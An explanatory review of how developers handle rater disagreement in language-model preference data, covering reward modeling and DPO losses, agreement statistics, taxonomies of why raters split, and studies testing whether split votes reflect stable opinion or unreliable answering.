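# Rater disagreement in preference data: whether contested examples help or hurt alignment training

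## Preference data, rater agreement and four things called variance

Preference data record which of a language model's responses people prefer. Developers use them late in training, once a model has learned to predict text, to teach it to follow instructions and give answers that people find helpful. The basic unit is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses and a judgment of which is better. The people who judge are raters, although many papers call them annotators.

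Raters nearly all pick the same response on some pairs, but often their votes split. Researchers disagree about what developers should do with these contested examples. The examples may be noise that makes the trained model worse, especially at following instructions, but they may also carry information that a majority vote discards.

Suppose five raters score two responses from 1 to 5. All five give response A a 4, while response B gets 5, 5, 5, 4 and 1. Both average 4, so a dataset of averages would show a tie. But the variance of the scores, meaning the average squared distance from the mean, is 0 for A and (1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 9)/5 = 2.4 for B. Three raters scored B higher than A, one scored them the same, and one gave B the lowest possible score.

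Recording only the winner of a vote loses information in the same way. When five raters compare responses A and B, the dataset records A as the winner whether A wins 5–0 or 3–2. This winner is the majority label. A soft label stores the share of raters who preferred each response, so A would get 1.0 after the 5–0 vote and 0.6 after the 3–2 vote.

### Collecting preference pairs

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure, in which a language model writes two responses to a prompt and a person marks the one they prefer. Real collections are usually more elaborate. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset released by the chip company NVIDIA, for which three to five raters independently judged each pair on a scale from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better). The scale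 deliberately had no zero, so that raters could not avoid a choice by calling a tie. They could avoid it only by marking neither response as valid.

When raters must choose between two responses they find about equally good, they choose more or less at random, so a group of them will split even though they all hold the same opinion. If the dataset keeps only the direction of each vote, such a near-tie looks the same as a pair on which raters hold strong and opposite views. Strength ratings help distinguish the two, since votes of −1, 1 and −1 suggest a near-tie, unlike votes of −3, 3 and −3. Other datasets, such as MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs), let raters call a tie. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that ties made up 26% of the judgments in the version of MultiPref it used.

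MultiPref is also unusual in having four judgments per pair, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from crowdworkers. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) point out in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that the major public preference datasets either used a single rater or merged several raters' judgments into one label. In such a dataset, contested examples look the same as unanimous ones. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that UltraFeedback and Nectar got their labels from GPT-4 rather than from people.

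Disagreement also depends on which responses the raters see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 language models. When the researchers drew four responses from one model in the usual way, the set included a response that leaned towards traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Prompting a model to write four responses that represent diverse values raised this to 60%. A dataset can therefore miss a real disagreement if raters never see the responses that would divide them. The researchers used this prompting method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons in which at least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of responses.

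### How models learn from the pairs

Most training methods start from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r(x,y)$, the reward, and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

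Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a reward difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

This makes the strong assumption that all raters share one reward function and that votes split only because each vote is partly random. A 3–2 vote is then a sign that the responses are close in quality. The formula can't represent two groups of raters with firm, opposing views. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) accounts for raters' ability by multiplying the reward difference by an ability factor. When that factor is zero, the labels are random. Good raters judging similar responses and poor raters judging very different responses can then produce equally unreliable labels, so a split vote alone isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

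A reward model is a neural network that learns to predict $r$. It's typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $y_w$ is the response that won, $y_l$ is the one that lost and $\phi$ stands for the network's parameters. The loss falls as the reward gap, the difference between the two scores, grows in the winner's favour. Developers then train the language model $\pi$ by reinforcement learning to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting away from the model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ that they started with:

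$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution, in which the best language model is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving this for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The Bradley–Terry formula then contains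 nothing except the probabilities of the two language models, and developers can train directly on the pairs with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Both losses treat every pair as a clear win for one side. To train on a soft label, developers can use both directions of the vote. If a share $p$ of raters preferred A and $\Delta$ is the reward gap in favour of A, the loss for the pair is

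$$-\big[\,p \log \sigma(\Delta) + (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta)\,\big]$$

A majority label for A effectively sets $p = 1$ whatever the vote was, so training favors an ever wider gap on a 3–2 pair just as it does on a 5–0 pair.

One practical problem with soft labels is that a few raters give only a rough estimate of $p$. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculate that estimating $p$ to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence takes 97 judgments if opinion is evenly divided, and 35 if it's divided 90–10. HelpSteer2-Preference collected three to five judgments per pair, and many datasets have only one. If 80% of all potential raters prefer A, five raters picked at random will still split 3–2, one way or the other, about a quarter of the time.

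### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same judgment. Five raters form ten pairs. All ten pairs agree after a 5–0 vote, but only four agree after a 3–2 vote.

Raw agreement looks better than it is, because two people who flip coins also agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the agreement that researchers observed and $p_e$ is the agreement they would expect by chance, then

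$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The correction can be large. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people compared two arguments for persuasiveness, and pairs of raters agreed 56% of the time. With chance at 50% that works out to (0.56 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.12, and the paper's own figure, for a related measure named Krippendorff's alpha, is 0.118.

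Kappa has several versions. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) uses a weighted kappa, which treats a large disagreement as worse than a small one, and Fleiss's kappa, which handles more than two raters. Language models that act as judges show the same gap between raw and chance-corrected agreement. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), models comparing responses agreed with each other 78% of the time on average, but Fleiss's kappa was only 0.39.

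Disagreement is common in preference data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used individual raters' judgments from two datasets to count the pairs on which raters preferred different responses, excluding pairs where no rater had more than a slight preference. These contested pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2, the dataset that HelpSteer2-Preference extends. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Kappa also depends on the question raters answer. The HelpSteer2 figure is based on the difference between the two responses' helpfulness scores. When raters on the same project compared the responses directly, kappa was 0.489.

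Published agreement figures can be much higher than this when researchers calculate them after filtering the data. The kappa of 0.489 comes from the raw judgments in HelpSteer2-Preference. Wang and colleagues then kept only the three most similar judgments for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three were more than two points apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. They next excluded the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero, which raised it to 0.878. In one of their examples, an excluded pair has votes of −1, −1 and 1, which a majority vote would have recorded as a win for response 1. The later HelpSteer3-Preference dataset, with 40,476 pairs, has a kappa of 0.890, also calculated after removing outlying judgments and high-disagreement pairs. These figures measure agreement only in the filtered data, so they aren't evidence that raters mostly agreed in the first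 place.

### Four quantities called variance

Researchers who study which examples to train on often sort them by "variance", but they use the word for at least four different things.

| Term | What varies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rater variance | Different people's judgments of the same example | Five raters give one response 5, 5, 5, 4 and 1 |
| Response variance | The quality of a model's own responses to one prompt, as scored by a reward model | Some responses to a request for hacking instructions refuse and others comply |
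| Scorer variance | The verdicts of several models, or of one model run repeatedly, on the same example | GPT-4 judges one pair twelve times and picks A seven times |
| Dataset spread | The strength of preference from pair to pair across a dataset | Half of the pairs got 5–0 votes and half got 3–2 votes |

Rater variance and response variance are the easiest to mix up. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, use "preference variance" to mean a form of response variance. They sample several responses to a prompt, have a reward model estimate the chance that each one would beat each of the others, and take the variance of those chances. No raters vote at this stage. Their example of a low-variance prompt is "Are you an AI assistant?", to which all the responses are much the same, and their high-variance example is "How to hack a computer?".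 If raters all agreed that a refusal is the better answer to the hacking question, response variance would be high and rater variance would be zero. Conversely, a reward model may give a long answer and a short answer the same score while raters split over which length they prefer.

Even two measures of response variance can give opposite results. Guo and colleagues got better DPO results from prompts with high preference variance. *AIR* (2025) calculated the variance of the scores themselves across responses to the same instruction, and got better DPO results from instructions with low variance. Neither result bears directly on whether to keep pairs on which people disagree.

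Scorer variance is closer to rater variance, but researchers have to measure how close. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs twelve times each, and its verdicts were more consistent on pairs with a large reward gap. That result relates GPT-4 to a reward model and includes no new human votes. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), on correcting grammar, did include people. It used three verdicts from language models to decide which pairs to keep for training, and four human raters then checked 50 pairs with a 3–0 verdict and 50 with a 2–1 verdict. Where the humans reached a consensus, it matched the models' label for 77% of the 3–0 pairs and 58% of the 2–1 pairs. Agreement among models was therefore a useful but imperfect hint about human opinion in this small sample. Models can also agree because they share a bias.

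Dataset spread describes a whole collection, so it can't show whether any one pair is contested. Lin and colleagues define it as the variance, across pairs, of the probability $p$ that the preferred response wins. If every pair in a dataset had a $p$ of 0.6, every pair would be contested and the spread would be zero. *MixDPO* (2026) estimates something similar by letting the usually fixed $\beta$ in the DPO loss vary. The learned variance was generally highest for Community Alignment and tended to be lower for Anthropic's HH dataset, an early and widely used collection of judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness.

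### Three answers

One way to handle contested examples is to drop them or give them less weight. Wang and colleagues dropped them from HelpSteer2-Preference because they couldn't estimate the true preference with confidence, and because pairs with an average near zero might add noise to the reward model. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe filtering or down-weighting such items as current practice but object that this removes truly complex cases.

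Another answer is to keep contested examples and train on them as usual, on the grounds that they're informative and that errors in individual votes tend to cancel out over a large dataset. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) compared training only on unanimous pairs with training on every judgment from three raters, including conflicting ones. It concludes that models can often learn solid patterns from such noisy data.

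The remaining answer is to record the disagreement itself, either with soft labels, as in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), or with a distributional reward model, which predicts a spread of scores for a response instead of one number. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues favour distributional models because ordinary reward models predicted a clear winner even where raters were divided. Xu and colleagues go further and argue that variation in human judgments is worth preserving whether or not it improves the trained model's performance.

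## What raters disagree about

Developers can drop contested examples, keep them or record the split, and the best choice depends partly on why the raters disagreed. More careful rating would settle most of the splits if some raters were careless, but if they wanted different things from the response, more votes would only measure the division more precisely. The most direct evidence comes from *Diverging Preferences*, in which Zhang and colleagues read contested pairs from two datasets and classified the likely causes of disagreement.

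### How the study picked its pairs

The two datasets were MultiPref, with four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. HelpSteer2's original release left out many contested pairs, through much the same filtering as HelpSteer2-Preference later used. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) report in *HelpSteer2* that this filtering and other quality checks discarded about half of the judgments, and that weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.791 over the whole process. They recognised that some of the differences could come from personal preference instead of misunderstanding. Zhang and colleagues put the excluded samples back, which gave them about 12,000 pairs.

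MultiPref's raters chose the better response or called a tie, and marked any preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2's raters scored each response separately from 1 to 5, so Zhang and colleagues treated a difference of 1 point as a slight preference and 2 or more as a significant one. They counted a pair on which raters split as diverging only if at least one rater had a significant preference. These diverging pairs make up the contested 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2.

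The rule requires fairly little disagreement. If three raters think A is significantly better and the fourth thinks B is slightly better, the pair counts as diverging.

### Ten causes in four classes

The study's ten causes fall into four classes. The percentages are shares of the diverging pairs the researchers examined. One pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to about 160%.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
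|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | The prompt has more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
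| Refusals | Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Made-up facts, broken output and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

An underspecified prompt in HelpSteer2 asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the server's design in the first person. The other showed a database command line and asked what to do next. Both interpretations are reasonable, so a rater's choice depends on which one they had in mind.

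Style was the largest class, and length was the most common single cause in both datasets. When someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response went through the considerations in 356 words, and the other said in 53 that it depends on the person. Earlier research had found that raters as a group tend to favor long responses, but Zhang and colleagues found that individuals often disagree about how much detail they want. In an example of aesthetic taste, raters had to choose between two refried bean recipes written in the style of Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky".

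The refusal labels overlap, because two describe the reason for refusing and two describe which kinds of response the raters were comparing. When one prompt asked for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, one response refused and the other answered enthusiastically. Another prompt was an oddly spelled arithmetic problem, "!! Three x 9 minus s3v3n EQ-uals ??", which one response called impossible to evaluate and the other tried to interpret. Safety disagreements appeared only in MultiPref. That probably reflects the prompts more than the raters, since MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, while over 95% of HelpSteer2's prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people share their ChatGPT conversations.

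The last class covers mistakes in the responses. One HelpSteer2 prompt was a request for an efficient way to find a generator of a multiplicative group, a problem in number theory. One response recommended Pollard's rho algorithm, which factors whole numbers, and the other recommended the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists primes. Neither finds a generator by itself. Some raters may have missed the mistakes, and others may have disagreed about which was worse.

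These frequencies rest on few examples. Zhang and colleagues developed the categories while reading 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset. Three of them then labelled 50 new pairs from each to see how well they agreed. Kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as agreement. A version of Krippendorff's alpha that gives partial credit for overlapping sets was 0.68 and 0.62. The researchers agreed with one another far better than the raters had, but still differed fairly often about why a pair was contested.

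The 5% figure in the table can't come from a sample of 50, so the percentages probably describe the 100 pairs from each dataset. In a random sample of that size, a share of 20% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Sampling error alone could explain the difference between 38% and 44% for length, but not the difference between 16% and 0% for safety.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as length, complexity and the interpretation of an unclear prompt influence over 75% of disagreements. Xu and colleagues restate the result in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* as showing that pure annotation error accounts for fewer than 25% of cases. The taxonomy doesn't support that claim, because its error class describes flaws in the responses and it has no category for inattentive raters. If someone clicked the wrong button on the necklace question, the pair would look like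 a disagreement about length.

### Near-ties and divided opinion

Knowing why raters disagreed also doesn't tell us how strongly they disagreed, and neither does the vote. Suppose four raters each give both responses a 4. If they have to pick a winner, they may well split 2–2, for a soft label of 0.5. If instead two raters give A a 5 and B a 1, and the other two do the reverse, the vote and soft label are the same, and A and B again have equal average scores. But the variance of each response's scores is 4 in the second case and 0 in the first.

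The difference affects what a model should learn. In the near-tie, a model that learns to write either response will satisfy all four raters, but in the divided case, two raters will give the lowest possible score whichever response it learns.

Xu and colleagues similarly distinguish shared indifference from disagreement. They argue that datasets should record ties as a third outcome, because ties show that raters find two responses equally good, while opposing votes show that the responses trade one value against another.

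Zhang and colleagues provide a rough measure of real division by counting the pairs on which at least one rater significantly preferred A and at least one significantly preferred B. These made up 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, or 28% and 63% of the diverging pairs. The gap between the datasets may not mean much, because the order was reversed in the test sets that the researchers held out for their reward models. There, these pairs made up 15% of MultiPref (74 of 500) and 12% of HelpSteer2 (69 of 576). Overall, roughly one pair in eight had strong preferences on both sides. In the remaining diverging pairs, at least one side had only a slight preference.

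This count could overestimate or underestimate divided opinion. A rater who misreads a response can strongly prefer the wrong one, and one strong vote on each side doesn't show that the wider public is evenly split. But small groups of raters often miss a minority view. If a fifth of all potential raters strongly prefer B, four raters picked at random will include none of them 41% of the time.

Raters' reading behavior is another hint that some contested pairs are near-ties. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read two responses before choosing. Raters who went back and forth between the responses at least twice disagreed with others more often, which the researchers interpret as indecision. Raters who re-read the text agreed with others more often, so slow reading alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

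Some disagreements are clearly too large to be near-ties. For *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), native Arabic speakers scored the cultural appropriateness of model responses from 1 to 5. The 50 responses with the widest spread of scores had each received both a 1 and a 5. The researchers found no implausibly short rating times, which would have suggested rushing. Because they picked these 50 for their extreme spread, the result doesn't show how common such division is.

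### Where the argument came from

Well before anyone used preference data to train chatbots, researchers argued that disagreement carries information. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) studied a task in which people read a medical sentence and choose the relation it expresses between two terms. When a sentence stated that antibiotics are the first treatment for typhus, everyone chose "treats". People disagreed about a sentence saying that when antibiotics were scarce during World War II, DDT was used to control the insects that spread typhus. A reader can infer from this that antibiotics treat typhus, but the sentence doesn't state it directly.

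Aroyo and Welty concluded that disagreement is a signal with several possible meanings. The sentence may be vague, the available labels may be hard to tell apart, or a worker may be doing a bad job. To separate these, they showed each sentence to many workers and measured its clarity. If $n_k$ workers choose relation $k$, clarity is

$$\frac{\max_k n_k}{\sqrt{\sum_j n_j^2}}$$

which is 1 if everyone picks the same relation and about 0.71 if the votes split evenly between two. After setting aside the least clear sentences, they flagged workers who consistently disagreed with the crowd and rarely agreed with anyone else. They report that these measures were more than 90% effective at identifying poor workers. The pattern of votes needed about 15 workers per sentence to settle, several times the number of raters in MultiPref or HelpSteer2.

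Aroyo and Welty's work supports collecting disagreement, but it also gives a reason to be cautious about training on it. They gave unclear sentences less weight in training, because a machine shouldn't treat a sentence that confuses people as a strong example.

They also warned that detailed guidelines can raise agreement without improving the data, by pushing people into choices they don't believe in. HelpSteer2 is a possible example in preference data. During collection, Wang and colleagues clarified how to score helpfulness when a prompt's instructions are unclear, a situation Zhang and colleagues later called task underspecification. Agreement rose, but the project was also removing outlying scores and untrusted raters, so the effect of the guidelines alone is unknown.

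Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether disagreement was just noise around a single right answer. They had 50 people rate each pair of sentences on a slider from −50 to 50 for how likely one sentence was to be true given the other. After removing unreliable workers and unusable answers, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 judgments each. For each pair, they fitted two statistical models to some of the judgments, one with a single bell curve and one that could use several. They then checked which model better predicted ten judgments they had held back.

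If people were making random errors around one answer, fitting extra curves to their answers shouldn't have helped. Most pairs showed a single consensus, but for 20% of pairs a second group of answers carried more than a fifth of the weight. In one example, people disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful. Variance alone can't distinguish a single wide curve from two separate peaks. A wide curve can mean that people were unsure about a hard question, while two peaks suggest that they understood the sentences differently.

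Raters disagreed more when they had more context. In a separate experiment, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed raters two words, two sentences, or a paragraph and a sentence, and the average variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Longer texts take more effort to read, which could explain some of the increase, but the result still counts against the idea that raters would agree if the prompt gave more detail.

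Plank (2022) brought this research together in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* and coined the term "human label variation" for differences between plausible answers. She preferred "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right. Such variation can come from an ambiguous example, an uncertain rater, a real difference of opinion or a question with several correct answers. Plank distinguished it from errors such as lapses of attention, but noted that telling the two apart in practice was still an open problem.

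The position paper by Xu and colleagues, which Plank co-wrote, applies this argument to preference data. It describes three stages in how researchers have viewed variation: as noise to remove, then as a signal that can improve a model, and finally as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*), which developers preserve because it reflects the range of human values. Xu and colleagues recommend choosing raters who represent the population the model will serve, releasing each rater's judgments, and combining comparisons with scores and other feedback. When a system must choose one answer, they suggest recording the competing reasons alongside it, much as courts publish dissenting opinions.

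The paper offers no new experiments. Its evidence that variation in preference data is mostly legitimate comes largely from Zhang and colleagues, and the paper acknowledges that researchers still can't reliably separate legitimate variation from error.

The older research is only a partial guide to preference data. Aroyo and Welty asked raters what a sentence expresses, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski asked them what follows from it. Ambiguity is a natural explanation for disagreement on such questions, but in the taxonomy of Zhang and colleagues, ambiguous prompts account for only about a fifth of diverging pairs. Raters who understand a request the same way can still want answers of different lengths.

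### Inferring reasons and asking for them

Zhang and colleagues inferred the cause of each disagreement from the prompt and the responses, without asking the raters for their reasons. They may have noticed a difference in length when the rater cared about a factual detail, and the text doesn't show whether a rater chose carelessly.

They also classified only contested pairs. Two responses to the same prompt often differ in length or format even when raters agree which is better. Without the same analysis of high-agreement pairs, it's hard to know how often these differences caused the disagreement.

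One way to learn why raters disagree is to ask them for their reasons. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, raters chose a reason for each preference from a short list: more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful or other. The link between the reason they chose and whether they agreed with others fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). Such broad options may also hide why raters disagree, since two raters can both choose "more helpful" while preferring different responses.

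*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had seven people compare stories on several separate qualities as well as overall. For six of the seven, at least one quality matched their overall choice well, with a kappa between 0.47 and 0.83, which random answers wouldn't produce. That quality differed from person to person, with some caring more about a clear narrative and others about emotional immediacy. The raters' written comments are consistent with these different priorities, and they describe one pair on which the raters agreed because the difference in quality was clear.

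This is better evidence about raters' reasons than reading the stories alone, but it comes from only seven people. Each person gave both the separate ratings and the overall choice, so someone who liked a story might have rated it highly on everything. A rater can also give a sensible reason for a choice they would reverse a week later, which researchers can only discover by asking the same question again.

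## Whether disagreement is considered opinion or unreliable answering

A split vote shows what people want only if the raters would give much the same answers again. If five raters split 3–2 and each would repeat their choice next week, the vote reflects a real division, at least among those five. If all five were guessing, next week's vote could be 4–1 the other way.

The direct way to tell opinion from unreliable answering is to ask the same person the same question again, perhaps with different wording or with the responses in a different order. Hardly any preference datasets allow this, because they don't have one person judge the same response twice. Researchers can also look for patterns, since answers that follow from people's background, their training or a rule that predicts their other answers can't be purely random.

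### Answers without a preference behind them

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers have put great effort into combining raters' answers but very little into checking whether those answers express preferences at all. They draw on survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, were only weakly correlated on several issues. Many people seemed to answer without having an opinion. Later research found that people often form a preference on the spot, so the wording of the question affects it. For example, they choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate.

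Ghafouri and colleagues expect stable answers when one response is clearly better. They worry more about judgments of harm, political neutrality or emotional support. They suggest four tests of whether an answer is stable:

- The rater gives a similar answer to the same item later.
- The answer stays similar when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't.
- The rater prefers the same response when the order is reversed.
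- The rater takes a coherent position across different items about the same value.

Their experiments cover repetition, wording and a rough version of the last test, but not order.

### Asking the same person twice

One test of whether raters score consistently used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated model responses. Among 683 pairs of very similar items, each pair scored by one person, 136 (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

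Only 65 of these 136 pairs were true repeats, with identical prompts and responses. All but one of the rest had the same prompt but different responses, so the rater had a good reason to score them differently. A robustness check that applied the same thresholds to a wider pool of 43,933 pairs found a rate of 55%, which shows how much the figure depends on the choice of pairs.

In 44 pairs, the prompt, the response and the model were all the same. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these into four kinds:

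| Kind of answer | Pairs | Example of one person's scores | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no preference exists | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference: formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 | Ask the question better |
| Measurement artifact: the rating process failed | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
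| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political statement got 63 and 85 | Train on it |

These cases show that people sometimes contradict themselves badly, but not how often. The researchers classified only pairs whose scores had changed, so there is no count of exact repeats that matched. The classification also depends heavily on the type of content. The researchers reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so a changed score on a greeting counts as a non-attitude almost by definition.

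An inconsistent rater may still have a weak preference. If someone picks response A with probability $q$ each time, the chance that they give the same answer twice is

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

At $q = 0.75$ this is 62.5%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The Bradley–Terry model treats every vote as a random draw, so random inconsistency averages out if there are enough votes. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on a 75% preference can be defensible. Their stronger objection is to systematic variation. If raters lean towards whichever response they see first, collecting a hundred votes with A first will not remove the bias. Showing half of the raters B first would largely cancel it.

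### Changing the words

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. No prompt appeared twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts with similar meanings. They found seven pairs and judged three of the pairs equivalent.

On the equivalent pairs, 71% of raters' scores were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

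The results for individual pairs are more useful than the total. Two questions about how security researchers take apart an app to find weaknesses had average scores of 48.2 and 49.3, even though 22% of raters changed their scores by more than 30 points, because the changes went in both directions and cancelled out. On the reactor pair, 24% of raters changed their scores by more than 30 points, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Adding raters wouldn't remove a gap like that. The wording may have caused it, but the first prompt also asks for a rapid increase in reactivity, so some raters may have thought it more dangerous. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

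The other four pairs differed in ways that should affect the score, such as how graphic a description of animal abuse the user wanted. In 8% of cases, a rater scored the apparently milder prompt as more harmful by over 15 points. These reversals are harder to explain as a reasonable change of emphasis, although the rater may have had an unusual view or confused the ends of the scale.

### Removing inconsistent raters

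Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking result is that leaving out inconsistent raters reversed the majority harm label for 18.6% of the prompts in PluriHarms. The measure of inconsistency behind this number involves no repeated questions. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy and child harm, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater $a$ and each theme $t$ with at least five prompts, they calculated

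$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s scores within } t}{\text{expected variance of equally many of } a\text{'s scores, picked at random}}$$

A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much on privacy prompts as on unrelated prompts. Most raters had an average ratio below 1. The more consistent half of raters scored prompts 13.2 points higher for harm than the less consistent half, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and their average harm score was −0.65.

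However, prompts on the same theme can deserve different scores. Li and colleagues had a language model write each seed prompt in eleven versions, from completely benign to clearly harmful, and selected prompts from across that range. Suppose a theme has five prompts of rising severity. One rater scores them all 90, for a variance of 0. Another scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, for a variance of 800. If the two raters' scores vary equally across the whole dataset, the second rater will look less consistent, even if that rater would give the same scores again a week later. This could also help explain why the "consistent" raters gave higher scores, since anyone who scores every prompt about child harm near 100 will have a very low ratio on that theme.

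The 18.6% figure is also hard to trace. The paper's appendix describes a simulation that drew panels of five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful, with 50 as the cutoff. Panels from the more consistent half of raters reversed the full-pool panels' label on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%), and panels from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure may compare the two halves with each other, but the paper doesn't say so.

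Either way, the result shows that labels from small panels depend on who is on the panel. It doesn't show that the filtered labels are better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They also found that demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio, so a developer will have to test raters to find the unreliable ones.

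### Disagreement that follows a pattern

The best-known evidence that safety disagreements are systematic comes from DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), a 2023 dataset. One part contains 350 conversations between people and a chatbot, each rated for safety by 123 people from different demographic groups. With that many ratings, the share of raters who call a conversation unsafe has a margin of error of at most about 9 percentage points, so a near-even split is unlikely to be due to having too few raters. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, summarise the dataset's main finding as substantial disagreement that demographic factors systematically predicted.

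PluriHarms shows a similar pattern, but the effects are small. People who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher harm scores, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Li and colleagues found that these and other traits explained 2.3% of the variance in scores, or 6.9% with interactions between traits, while features of the prompts explained 27.3%. Raters' traits can't explain why one prompt scores higher than another on average, so the percentages for traits understate how much of the disagreement traits explain. Even so, a rater's background poorly predicts their answer on any one prompt.

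Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to infer each rater's labeling rule rather than start from demographics. They describe each conversation by the concepts it contains, such as a mention of weapons, and fit a simple model that predicts one rater's labels from those concepts. Under a typical rule, a conversation is unsafe if two or three particular concepts appear together. This is a partial substitute for asking the rater the same question twice, because random answers can't be predicted from the text.

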